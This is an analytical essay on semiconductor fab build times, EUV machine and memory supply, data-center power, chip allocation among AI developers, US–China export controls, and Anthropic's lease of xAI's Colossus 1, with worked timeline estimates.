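*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. The average time from the start of construction to the start of production was 682 days, or about 22 months. Design and permits took additional time. The average for all of the Americas over the 30 years was 736 days, which people often misquote as the US figure. US fabs took an average of 665 days in the 1990s and 918 in the 2010s.

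The last figure covers only 22 fabs, so a few slow projects could have raised it considerably. In the same decade, fabs took an average of 642 days in Taiwan and 675 in China. Size made little difference. Fabs that could process at least 100,000 wafers a month took 655 to 731 days, depending on the region, although they probably needed longer than smaller fabs to reach full output after opening.

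*Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction*, by the fab builder Exyte, puts the average time to build a fab in Taiwan at 19 months, from design and permits until the builder hands it over. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* breaks Exyte's figures into stages. In Taiwan, construction starts in month 6 and takes 13 months. In the United States, it starts in month 14 and takes 24, for a total of 38. American crews don't build around the clock, and Taiwanese contractors have so much practice that they can work from much simpler drawings.

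It isn't clear whether the 38 months for an American fab end at handover or later. According to Semiconductor Digest's report on a talk by an Exyte executive, they end when the fab can start making wafers, which is after handover. But VerWey's data suggest that they end at handover. In the 2010s, the time from the start of construction to first production was about eight months longer than Exyte's construction stage in Taiwan and six months longer in the United States, which would be enough time to install the first machines in an ordinary fab.

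Advanced fabs seem to need more time. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January the company had finished building its second fab in Arizona. In October, TSMC was still installing machines there and expected to start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, according to the transcript published by 张 (2026) in *台积电法说会*. That is about a year and a half after the building was ready.

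The first Arizona fab took even longer. TSMC began construction in spring 2021 and dates high-volume production to the last quarter of 2024, about three and a half years later. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US* attributes the long build to labor problems, rising costs and cultural barriers, and gives nearly five years from groundbreaking to production. That figure fits better if the count starts in May 2020, when TSMC announced the fab.

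TSMC reportedly wants to build its later Arizona fabs in about two years, though it has not confirmed this, and those two years would end well before volume production. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC will finish and equip the third fab in the second half of 2027, start trial production in 2028 and reach volume production in 2029. TSMC may be faster, since *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026) gives 2028 as the earliest date for the third fab to contribute.

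| Figure | Count starts | Count stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerWey, world average, 1990–2020 | construction | first production | 22 months |
| VerWey, US fabs of the 2010s | construction | first production | 30 months |
| Exyte, Taiwan | design and permits | handover | 19 months |
| Exyte, United States | design and permits | probably handover | 38 months |
| TSMC's first Arizona fab | construction | volume production | about 3.5 years |
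| TSMC, new generation of chips | development of the technology | volume production | 5–7 years |

The figure in the last row comes from TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), where Wei said there were "no shortcuts". It includes years of research, so it is the wrong figure for a chipmaker adding capacity for chips it already knows how to make.

Suppose TSMC decides in December 2026 to build a fab on an empty American site. At Exyte's pace, the building takes 38 months and is finished in February 2030. If installing machines and trial production take another 18 months, volume production starts in August 2031, and the first processors are ready around the end of that year. An analyst who assumed chips would arrive after 38 months would expect them almost two years too early. In Taiwan, the same steps would produce processors by mid-2030.

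US projects can also start late. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* lists uncertain federal funding, a lack of skilled workers and customer demand among the reasons companies postponed their projects.

### How much extra output is already coming

A chipmaker with land and permits in hand can move much faster than this. In October 2026, TSMC announced an additional fab in Tainan, Taiwan, and planned to start production there in the first half of 2028, some 14 to 20 months later. It had nearly 20 fabs under construction at the time, including packaging plants. The next table shows the ones that will make 3-nanometer chips, the second-newest generation TSMC produces. (Smaller numbers mean newer generations.)

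| Fab | Status | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, first new fab | on schedule | first half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | installing machines | third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional fab | announced October 2026 | first half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | under construction | 2028 |

TSMC also expects to more than double its yearly capacity for 2-nanometer chips in 2027. An AI breakthrough in December 2026 would come too late to affect most of this expansion. If it led to orders for new fabs, few would make chips before the second half of 2028.

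Chipmakers can still make more AI chips with the fabs they have. TSMC is converting machines for 5-nanometer chips to make 3-nanometer ones and running its existing lines more productively. It can also shift capacity from phone chips to AI chips. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, grew from 55% of TSMC's revenue in the last quarter of 2025 to 68% in the third quarter of 2026, while smartphones fell from 32% to 21%. Over that period, total revenue rose by 39%, with computing sales up about 71% and phone sales down about 9%. Part of this shift reflects prices and seasonal phone demand, but the supply of AI chips can clearly grow faster than the fabs' total output.

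Such shifts end once there are no phone chips left to displace. After that, growth depends on investment. TSMC spent $40.9 billion on plant and equipment in 2025 and planned $60 to 64 billion for 2026, an increase of about 50%. Analysts expect $75 to 90 billion for 2027. Capacity will grow more slowly than spending because each new generation needs more expensive machines for the same number of wafers.

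In January, TSMC forecast that its revenue from AI processors would grow by an average of 55 to 59% a year from 2024 to 2029. If each dollar of those sales bought 40% more computing speed every year, deliveries of compute would grow about 2.2-fold a year, slower than the threefold growth in world compute that Epoch AI assumed in its illustration of headroom. If OpenAI and Anthropic's compute grew fourfold a year from 20% of the world's total, they would then pass 80% in less than three years instead of almost five.

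TSMC's forecast is probably too low. Between January and October, the company raised its forecast for total revenue growth in 2026 from close to 30% to 44%. But if the forecast is even roughly right, the leading developers will soon have to compete harder for each other's chips.

### Lithography machines

A lithography machine uses light to print a chip's pattern onto a wafer. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength allows finer lines. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. Export controls keep these machines out of China, which is one reason China is short of advanced chips. According to VerWey, a single machine ships in 40 freight containers, on 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

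ASML shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025. It put its 2026 capacity at around 65 machines and planned to add 30% in 2027 and perhaps another 30% in 2028 (ASML, 2026), which would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. In October, its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the planned supply for both years would not fully meet demand, according to dpa-AFX's *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook* (2026). Some customers already want to place orders for 2029 and 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

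When production of EUV machines rises by 30%, chip output rises by less, because most of the machines in use are older. Suppose chipmakers had 300 EUV machines at the end of 2025, roughly what ASML had sold by then. Deliveries of 65, 85 and 110 over the next three years would bring the total to 560 by the end of 2028, so the number in use would grow by only 22 to 24% a year.

Printing capacity would grow somewhat faster than that. ASML's next model, due in early 2027, processes up to 260 wafers an hour, 13% more than the current one. ASML also sells upgrades for machines chipmakers already own, and these add capacity much sooner than a new machine in a new fab. But memory makers need EUV machines too. They bought 46% of ASML's equipment by value in the third quarter of 2026, so a processor maker can't count on getting all the new EUV machines.

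TSMC's statements about equipment became more cautious during the year. In July, its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said the company foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion. In October, he acknowledged that equipment supply was tight but said TSMC worked with its suppliers well in advance. A rival chipmaker expanding in a hurry would probably have to wait behind TSMC for equipment.

### Packaging and memory

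CoWoS, TSMC's packaging method, mounts a processor and its high-bandwidth memory on a shared base whose fine wiring carries data between them. A shortage of memory or packaging can leave finished processors unusable.

Suppose fabs make enough processors for 12 million AI chips in a year, packaging plants can handle 11 million, and there is enough memory for 9 million. Memory then limits production to 9 million chips. Increasing fab output by 50% would not change that total, but 20% more memory would raise it to 10.8 million. Designers can also use less memory per chip. If each chip uses seven memory stacks instead of eight, the original supply is enough for 10.3 million, though those chips may run large models more slowly.

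Packaging is probably the easier shortage to fix. TSMC already gets a yield above 98% on its largest packages, and a packaging plant is much cheaper than a fab. TSMC will spend 10 to 20% of its 2026 budget on packaging, testing and a few smaller items combined. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that Huang promised enough CoWoS capacity to meet customers' demand. Customers may also be able to use Intel's EMIB method instead, although 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026) reports that Wei thinks CoWoS remains their first choice.

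Larger packages will use up some of the new capacity. Chipmakers measure package size in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, about 860 square millimeters. TSMC now makes packages of 5.5 reticles and plans one of 14 reticles, with up to 20 memory stacks, for 2028. By area alone, a standard wafer has room for 15 of the current packages but only five of the new ones. Each new package would do more work, so a forecast should count compute and memory instead of packages.

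Memory will probably be harder to expand. SK Hynix's chief executive expects high-bandwidth memory to remain in short supply through 2030. He has an interest in saying so, since customers who fear a shortage sign longer contracts at higher prices. But ASML expects its equipment sales to memory makers to rise by about 75% in 2026, which suggests that those companies also expect the shortage to last.

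Memory makers can switch production from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory, just as TSMC can switch from phone chips to AI chips. But this reduces total memory output, because high-bandwidth memory takes up about three times as much wafer area as the same amount of ordinary memory. The switch also raises prices for phones and computers, and TSMC has already warned that rising component prices are hurting its consumer business.

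Beyond that, the makers need new fabs. In VerWey's data, South Korean fabs took 620 days on average from the start of construction to first production. A memory fab that broke ground in Korea in December 2026 might start production in August 2028, and its maker would then spend months improving the yield. If the shortage does last through 2030, either demand will have kept growing faster than the new fabs' output or the makers will have built too few fabs.

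American plants may not help much before then. Tom's Hardware's *CHIPS Act beneficiaries 'mired in NIMBY fights and two-year permits'* reports that environmental reviews and local protests held up Micron's memory fab in New York, SK Hynix's high-bandwidth memory plant in Indiana and a $2 billion packaging plant in Arizona.

### How buyers divide the output

Suppose the world makes 10 million H100-equivalents of AI chips one year and 15 million the next, an increase of 50%. A buyer whose share rises from 10% to 20% gets 1 million in the first year and 3 million in the second, so its deliveries triple. Everyone else's deliveries grow by a third, from 9 million to 12 million. If total production had stayed at 10 million, the buyer's deliveries would still have doubled, but everyone else's would have fallen by 11%.

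The buyer's total compute grows proportionally less than its deliveries because it already has older chips. If it starts the second year with 2 million H100-equivalents, it ends with 5 million, compared with 3.5 million if its share had not changed. Doubling its share therefore gives it 43% more compute by the end of the year, without any new fabs.

How quickly a developer can do this depends on the chips it uses. Nvidia can redirect finished processors from one customer to another within weeks. Google's and Amazon's own processors have different designs, so a fab can't make them from half-finished Nvidia wafers. A developer that wants more of them has to wait four to six months for new wafers, and TSMC must have spare capacity.

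Outbidding rivals also works less well at TSMC than at an auction. TSMC describes its pricing as "strategic, not opportunistic", and it starts planning with customers at least two to three years ahead. Cloud companies, which buy from TSMC's customers, now ask TSMC for capacity directly. By October, TSMC was sending teams to check whether American data centers were on schedule and had power. A developer still waiting for a grid connection may therefore find it harder to get chips.

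Long-term contracts restrict bidding further. A buyer promises to take a certain amount of output over several years and may pay some of the money in advance, which the supplier can spend on new capacity. The contract makes the supplier safer if demand collapses, and gives the buyer a claim on output that a later bidder can't easily take. Fouquet said in October that chipmakers were getting more of these commitments from their customers.

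The effect on a would-be leader is easy to calculate:

largest possible share = share already under contract to the buyer + share not under contract to anyone

Suppose contracts cover 80% of next year's output, including 10% for the buyer in the example. The buyer can reach 20% by buying half of what is left, or 30% by buying all of it. If contracts cover 95%, it can get at most 15% unless another customer gives up contracted chips. That is 2.25 million H100-equivalents, compared with 3 million at a 20% share. Suppliers rarely disclose how much of their output is under contract, so estimates should cover several possible values.

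A developer could also try to secure its own fab. Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX, the parent of xAI, are planning one called Terafab. In October, Wei said that TSMC was discussing whether it could use capacity there, but he insisted that TSMC would have to operate any such fab. If xAI had first claim on the output, its rivals could not outbid it for those chips. A newcomer that developed its own process would probably need at least the five to seven years that TSMC allows for a new generation. If TSMC ran Terafab, it could use an existing process there, and the remaining wait would be the time needed to construct the building, get the machines and spend months raising the yield.

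## How to combine the waits into one timeline

A developer can order generators, start a building and reserve chips in the same week, so most of the waiting happens at the same time. The new data center opens when the last of these is ready. To estimate that date:

1. For each input, list the sources the developer could really use and take the shortest wait.
2. Compare the inputs and take the longest of those waits.
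3. Check how much the chosen source can supply each year, and how much of that rivals have already reserved.

Suppose a 1 GW site can use either large gas turbines, which take 60 months, or small ones, which take 27. If the developer chooses the small turbines, the building takes 24 months and the chips take six, the site opens after 27 months, because all three waits run at the same time. Power is then on the critical path, the chain of steps whose total length sets the finishing date. Getting the chips sooner would not make the site open earlier, and getting the turbines seven months sooner would bring the opening forward by only three months, because the building would then finish last.

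The correct timeline in this example is less than half as long as people often estimate. Some add the waits together, which gives 57 months, and others use the wait for the slowest source of power, which gives 60.

Waits add up when the steps can't overlap. If large turbines take three years to arrive and another year to install, the total wait for their power is four years. The choices of building and power source also have to be compatible, since an empty factory saves construction time only if it has gas or a grid connection nearby.

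The rule gives a somewhat optimistic date, because any one late input delays the whole site. If power, building and chips each have an 80% chance of being ready within 27 months, and their delays are unrelated, the chance that all three are ready in time is 51%.

For large projects, the biggest errors come from ignoring volume. Fuel cells can arrive within months, which makes them look like the best choice for any site. But Bloom Energy planned to be able to make only 2 GW of them a year, so an order for 8 GW would take it four years even if it had no other customers. For a large order, the formula is:

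finishing time = wait for the first delivery + amount needed ÷ amount the developer can get per year

### A worked case: adding 8 gigawatts

As an example, I use a developer that decides in December 2026 to add 8 GW of facility power in the United States. That would run about 6.2 GW of IT equipment, or 7.4 million H100-equivalents if the chips were Nvidia GB200s. In a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expected OpenAI to add roughly this much capacity in 2027. At the typical price given by Epoch AI, 8 GW costs about $240 billion, which I assume the developer can raise.

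The developer has reserved nothing. It can go from bare land to running chips in about 16 months, and can get new chips made in four to six months. Power takes longer to get and is scarcer. Small turbines, piston engines, fuel cells and solar panels could power about 10 GW of new data centers a year for all developers combined. Large turbines and grid connections arrive later. The table shows three sets of assumptions about what the developer could get, with months counted from December 2026.

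| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small generators, fuel cells and solar start to supply power | month 16 | month 18 | month 24 |
| Developer's part of the 10 GW a year they support | half | a quarter | a tenth |
| Large turbines and the grid start to add 2 GW a year | month 30 | month 36 | month 60 |
| First capacity opens | April 2028 | June 2028 | December 2028 |
| All 8 GW open, nothing reserved | October 2029 | November 2030 | August 2033 |
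| All 8 GW open, everything ordered two years earlier | October 2027 | November 2028 | August 2031 |

In the middle case, the small sources supply 3.75 GW by December 2029. Small and large sources together then add 4.5 GW a year, so the last 4.25 GW takes a little over 11 months. The whole project takes about four years, but estimates range from under three years to almost seven.

Most of the range comes from the developer's share of the small generators, and that share is a guess. If manufacturers doubled production of these generators, the middle case would finish in January 2030, ten months sooner. An empty factory with rented turbines could provide a few hundred megawatts much earlier, as xAI showed in Memphis, but it would hardly change the date for all 8 GW.

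The timeline also depends on whether the developer can get enough chips and workers. In the middle case, it adds up to 3.5 GW of IT power a year. Patel estimated that the world's current chip supply is enough for 20 to 30 GW a year, so the developer would need 12 to 17% of that supply. That seems possible if it orders soon. The fast case needs 18 to 27%, which only the largest buyers could hope for. Patel thought OpenAI would get about a quarter of the Nvidia Blackwell chips that went into service in 2026. The developer could also be short of workers. Abilene had about 5,000 workers at its peak for 1.2 GW, so at that ratio, building all 8 GW at once would take around 33,000.

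If the same developer had ordered its sites, turbines and chips in December 2024, its schedule would move two years earlier. In the middle case, it would have 1.25 GW running in December 2026 and all 8 GW by November 2028. Without the early orders, it would have only about 1 GW by then.

The second schedule may even be too slow, because turbine makers had smaller backlogs in 2024 than they do now. But the developer would have had to commit to 6.2 GW of IT power when OpenAI, the leading user, had 0.6 GW. Very few companies would have taken that risk, and one that did could have lost most of its deposits if demand had fallen short.

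### What a sudden advantage can change

If the developer with nothing reserved made a breakthrough in December 2026, it would get no hardware from this project before April 2028, even in the fast case. Until then, deliveries would follow orders companies had placed before the breakthrough, as with developers A and B.

Google ran into this problem at the end of 2025. According to Patel, it had agreed to sell Anthropic a million of its own AI processors before its executives realized how badly they would need them. When demand for its Gemini models then jumped, Google asked TSMC to make more processors. TSMC replied that it was sold out and could offer perhaps 5 to 10% more for 2026. Google had plenty of money and a popular model, but it had to wait until 2027 for most of the extra chips. Patel inferred this from wafer orders and data center contracts, so some details may be wrong.

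Google has since begun paying much further ahead. Patel says that a large part of Google's roughly $180 billion investment budget for 2026 went to deposits for turbines due in 2028 and 2029, and another part to data centers for 2027. An analyst who divided the whole budget by the price of a gigawatt would therefore overestimate the compute added in 2026 and underestimate later additions.

Google's rivals could avoid such waits by renting chips that were already running, and Patel expected Anthropic to do so.

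### How compute tripled in 2025

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. This is consistent with waits of several years because most of the projects that opened in 2025, including New Carlisle and Abilene, had started earlier. An observer who counted sites under construction at the end of 2024 could have predicted much of the next year's growth.

The stock was also small compared with yearly deliveries. If it tripled in 2025, that year's deliveries were twice the stock at the start of the year. Epoch AI also estimates that deliveries in 2025 were 2.7 times those in 2024, so the 2024 deliveries equaled about 74% of the stock at the end of 2024. The stock would therefore have grown by about 74% in 2025 even if deliveries had stayed at their 2024 level.

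The rest of the growth came from larger deliveries of better chips. The biggest cloud companies increased their investment by about 70% in 2025, and AI chips have been getting about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together these would multiply the compute delivered by 2.2, which is less than 2.7, but some of each year's investment pays for things that arrive in other years.

The growth in 2023 fits the rule less well. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled the following year, long before anyone could have built a new fab in response. According to Patel, chipmakers shifted capacity from phones and personal computers to AI, which made existing factories the fastest source of additional AI chips. An analyst who looked only at construction times would have missed this source.

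Patel thinks this reserve is now exhausted, since Nvidia has become the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. I think he slightly overstates this, because smartphones still made up 21% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But a second fourfold jump in a year would be much harder than the first.

### Which input is scarcest

Patel considers chips the biggest limit already. By 2028 or 2029, he expects the supply of chips to depend mainly on the EUV lithography machines that print them. He calculates how many machines a gigawatt of IT power needs:

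1. A gigawatt of Rubin, Nvidia's newest chip, takes about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometer processors. Each wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes.
2. Other processors and about 170,000 wafers of memory bring the total to 2 million passes.
3. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it makes about 590,000 passes a year.
4. Each gigawatt therefore keeps about 3.5 machines busy for a year.

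Patel expected about 700 EUV machines to be in use by 2030. If they made only AI chips, they could produce enough each year to use 200 GW of IT power. ASML has since announced a faster expansion than he assumed. If it reaches 110 machines a year in 2028 and stays there, chipmakers would have about 780 by the end of 2030, enough to make chips for 220 GW a year.

The speed in step 3 is also uncertain. Patel's 75 wafers an hour is only a third of the rated speed of ASML's current model. Machines in production run below their rating, but if they actually processed 150 wafers an hour, the same machines could support twice as many gigawatts. Even 200 GW a year is about ten times what Patel expected the United States to add in 2026. His calculation therefore applies better to the end of the decade than to the next two or three years, when fabs and memory are more likely to limit production.

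Martin Alderson, a technology blogger, expects memory to limit the industry sooner. In early 2026, he argued that the supply of memory chips capped AI infrastructure at about 15 GW until 2027, and that new fabs would ease the shortage in 2028. That is hard to reconcile with Patel's estimate of 20 GW of new capacity in the United States in 2026 alone. I wouldn't rely on Alderson's number, although the price he tracks for ordinary computer memory did almost quadruple between May and December 2025.

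The case for power rests mostly on how slowly the United States builds its grid. Quartz cites an estimate that the country needs about 5,000 miles of new high-voltage lines a year, and gives two counts for 2024, 888 miles and 322, both far below that. In PJM's region, the average time from a power plant's application to its operation rose from under two years in 2008 to over eight in 2025. A new line between states can need up to 11 years just for permits. The need for local consent makes the wait even harder to predict. Texas, for example, stopped approving large data centers in August 2026.

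Patel argues that developers don't have to wait for the grid. He counts 16 makers of gas-powered generating equipment, and he thinks small turbines, engines, fuel cells and solar power could each supply tens of gigawatts by the end of the decade. These sources cost more than grid power, but AI developers can afford them. An hour on an H100 costs a cloud company about $1.40, and doubling the price of power would raise that to about $1.50. Patel considers labor a major constraint, though he expects builders to ease it by assembling more of each data center in factories.

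Epoch AI's records also suggest that getting power in the US is less of an obstacle than the queues imply, since the largest AI data centers have gone from empty land to operation in under two years. But that figure covers only completed sites, not projects still waiting for power, so the average developer probably faces a longer wait.

Idle equipment can help show whether power or chips are scarcer. Chips sit in warehouses when power is scarcer, while a shortage of chips leaves finished data centers empty or makes their owners settle for chips they like less. Patel saw signs of both shortages. Google had to install many Nvidia chips because it couldn't get enough of its own made, while several cloud companies fell short of their targets because data centers opened late.

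I think chips do more to limit the world total, while power more often determines how soon a developer without reservations can expand. For that developer, whether chips or power is the limit matters less than one might expect. In the 8 GW case, if power were unlimited and the developer could get 10% of today's chip output, it would have enough chips to add 2.6 to 3.9 GW of facility power a year. Starting in April 2028, it would finish between May 2030 and May 2031. The middle case, in which power was the limit, ended in November 2030.

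### When rivals face different limits

The United States and China are short of different things. In the opinion piece *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, Heffernan writes that China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. But he estimates that the Huawei chips made since 2025 can use no more than about a tenth of China's data center capacity by the end of 2026.

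In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a November 2026 Epoch AI study, Cottier and Bye describe a Huawei campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, as one of China's largest data centers by AI compute. They estimate that it has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2.

Epoch AI's analysts estimated the site's power by measuring its cooling towers in satellite images, as they do for American data centers. To tell whether a building was running, they looked for the colored smears that spinning fans leave in the images. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, they estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales, allowing for the delay before installation. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. They also compared their power estimate with the site's 304 MW substation and 230 MW of backup generators.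 The comparison supports the power estimate but is little evidence of how many chips are inside.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the campus at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of IT power. That is about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, so the campus needs about two and a half times as much electricity as Colossus 2 for the same compute. Horinger also took longer to open. Its first building was running by June 2025, 20 months after contractors began clearing land in October 2023, while Abilene and New Carlisle took about 16 months.

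The gap has probably widened since the study. Colossus 2 reached almost 1.5 million H100-equivalents by late November, which lowers Horinger's figure to about 5%. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 104,000 in December with another building and 141,000 in early 2028 with one more. By then, Meta's Hyperion site could have 3.7 million.

Horinger is weak evidence about China as a whole because it is a single campus with less than 2% of the country's AI compute, by one recent estimate. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents and expects 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews.

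Production figures show the national gap more clearly. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of the 23 million H100 equivalents it estimates Nvidia will ship. In September, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company could not meet demand even in China, according to Tom's Hardware (*Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

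Huawei's scarcest input is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 has four parts:

| Source of memory | Huawei chips it supports in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory of a more ordinary kind | 750,000 |
| Foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled earlier or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile during 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times the domestic supply that year would raise it to only about 11%. New fabs should ease the memory shortage later in the decade, but Huawei's chips will also fall further behind Nvidia's in speed. Its manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy EUV machines, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese versions until after 2030.

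SMIC may still expand quickly with older machines. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that SMIC aims to increase its output of 7- and 5-nanometer wafers fivefold in two years, to 100,000 a month. Those wafers would add few AI chips if memory remained the limit.

The volume check gives a much longer wait for a Chinese developer than for an American one. If a Chinese developer already had 8 GW of facility power and filled it as densely as Horinger, it would need about 2.9 million H100-equivalents, or more than three years of Huawei's entire output at the 2026 rate. An American developer filling the same 8 GW with GB200s would need 7.4 million H100-equivalents, or about four months of Nvidia's output.

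### How export controls change the waits

Chinese developers get much of their compute from abroad, so American policy can change their wait faster than building factories can. Since January 2026, the US government has considered applications to sell China the Nvidia H200, an older chip with the same peak speed as the H100. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exports of 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. That compute would be more than three times Huawei's output for the year. But the Chinese government has in effect blocked these imports to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips.

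The United States has since tightened its controls again. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* describes the likely effects. Remote access to foreign data centers provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute, and smuggled chips provide another fifth. Tencent's president has said that training of its Hunyuan models will slow. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are thought to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, while smaller developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have smaller reserves. Some may rent compute in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan through middlemen.

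These waits protect the American lead in compute even while power shortages slow its growth. If a lack of power kept half of Nvidia's 2028 output idle, Huawei's output would equal about 2% of the Nvidia chips in use instead of about 1%, assuming Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Chinese developers would need foreign chips, or access to them, to catch up in compute much sooner.

The lead in compute has so far produced a much smaller lead in AI models. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives the United States roughly 16 times China's computing power but puts the best Chinese models only about six months behind. If China has 4.6 million H100-equivalents, the ratio can't describe all AI compute, because the United States would then have 74 million, and chip makers had sold only about 20 million worldwide by the end of 2025. Nvidia's sales for 2026 would bring that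 total to 43 million. ServerNews applies the ratio to compute for training, which is more plausible. It also reports that the Institute for Progress attributes much of China's success to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A Chinese developer can do that without waiting for a new data center.

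## How to count capacity that can be taken over instead of built

In May 2026, Anthropic gained access to more than 300 megawatts of running AI chips within about a month by renting them from xAI. A developer that starts with bare land needs about 16 months to get any chips running. Taking over existing capacity can therefore change a race much sooner than building new capacity can. To count capacity that is taken over, an analyst needs to know how much compute changes hands, when the new user can start using it, who loses it, and how long the new user can keep it.

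### Renting a rival's data center

Anthropic badly needed compute that spring. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. On May 6, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, which has over 220,000 Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimates the site's capacity at about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

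The deal then grew. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms that SpaceX, xAI's parent company, filed with US regulators in June to those Anthropic filed in October.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | about 325,000 chips at Colossus 1 and 2 | not stated |
| Monthly fee at full delivery | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| Most that Anthropic would pay in total | $44–46 billion | $120.5 billion |
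| Full delivery | after June 2026 | December 2026 |
| Earliest notice to cancel | about August 2026 | January and March 2027 |

Under the October terms, this lease costs about $37 billion a year. People still quote $15 billion, which was correct in June.

Neither filing gives the capacity in H100-equivalents, but we can estimate it roughly from the fees. In June, Anthropic was renting about 105,000 chips at Colossus 2 in addition to those at Colossus 1. If each Colossus 2 chip was as fast as 2.5 H100s, roughly the speed of Nvidia's GB200, the lease across both sites came to about 560,000 H100-equivalents at $2,230 each per month. At that price, $3.1 billion a month pays for 1.4 million H100-equivalents. If the price has since risen by 30%, the same amount pays for about 1.1 million. Either figure is close to the total compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025.

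Anthropic did not have all of this capacity by the autumn. SpaceX's third-quarter report shows that one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid it about $1.68 billion a month. That is just over half the full fee, so an estimate for September based on the October contract would have been much too high.

xAI competes with Anthropic but had a reason to rent computing capacity to it, because xAI had more chips than it could use well. According to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*, xAI used less than half of Colossus's computing capacity in 2025. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link the site to its other data centers.

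Colossus 1 contains several types of chip, which makes it poorly suited to training a large model. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that Anthropic uses it to run finished models instead. The count of H100-equivalents therefore overstates the training capacity xAI gave up. Anthropic could still gain research compute from the deal by moving customers' requests to Colossus 1 and running experiments on the chips that used to handle them.

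### How long the tenant can keep it

Either company can cancel its part of the arrangement with 90 days' notice after January and March 2027, so Anthropic could lose the chips between April and June. Musk said in May that SpaceX had asked for a short lease. "We might need it back at some point," he wrote, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*.

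Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are safer than its SpaceX lease, because most of them can't be cancelled unless one side seriously breaks the terms (Infobae, *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo*, 2026). But much of Anthropic's future capacity depends on other companies' financing, buildings or permits. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that the SpaceX lease could end before the capacity meant to replace it arrives.

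Cancellation does not look imminent. SpaceX earns much more from renting out compute than from its own Grok models, and Musk said in November that Anthropic would most likely want another 10 GW, although there is no contract for it. An estimate for late 2027 should still include one case in which Anthropic keeps the chips and another in which xAI takes them back, because the two differ by more than a million H100-equivalents.

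### Why a transfer counts twice

At the end of 2025, Anthropic had at least 1.0 million H100-equivalents and xAI had about 0.65 million, by Epoch AI's May estimates. Anthropic was ahead by a ratio of 1.5. If it had added 0.3 million from a newly built data center, the ratio would have risen to 2.0. Taking the same 0.3 million from xAI gives:

(1.0 + 0.3) ÷ (0.65 − 0.3) = 3.7

The transfer raises the ratio so much because xAI loses almost half of its compute. If Anthropic had instead rented chips from a cloud company whose previous tenants were banks and drug makers, the ratio would again have been 2.0. An analyst therefore has to find out who used the chips before the transfer.

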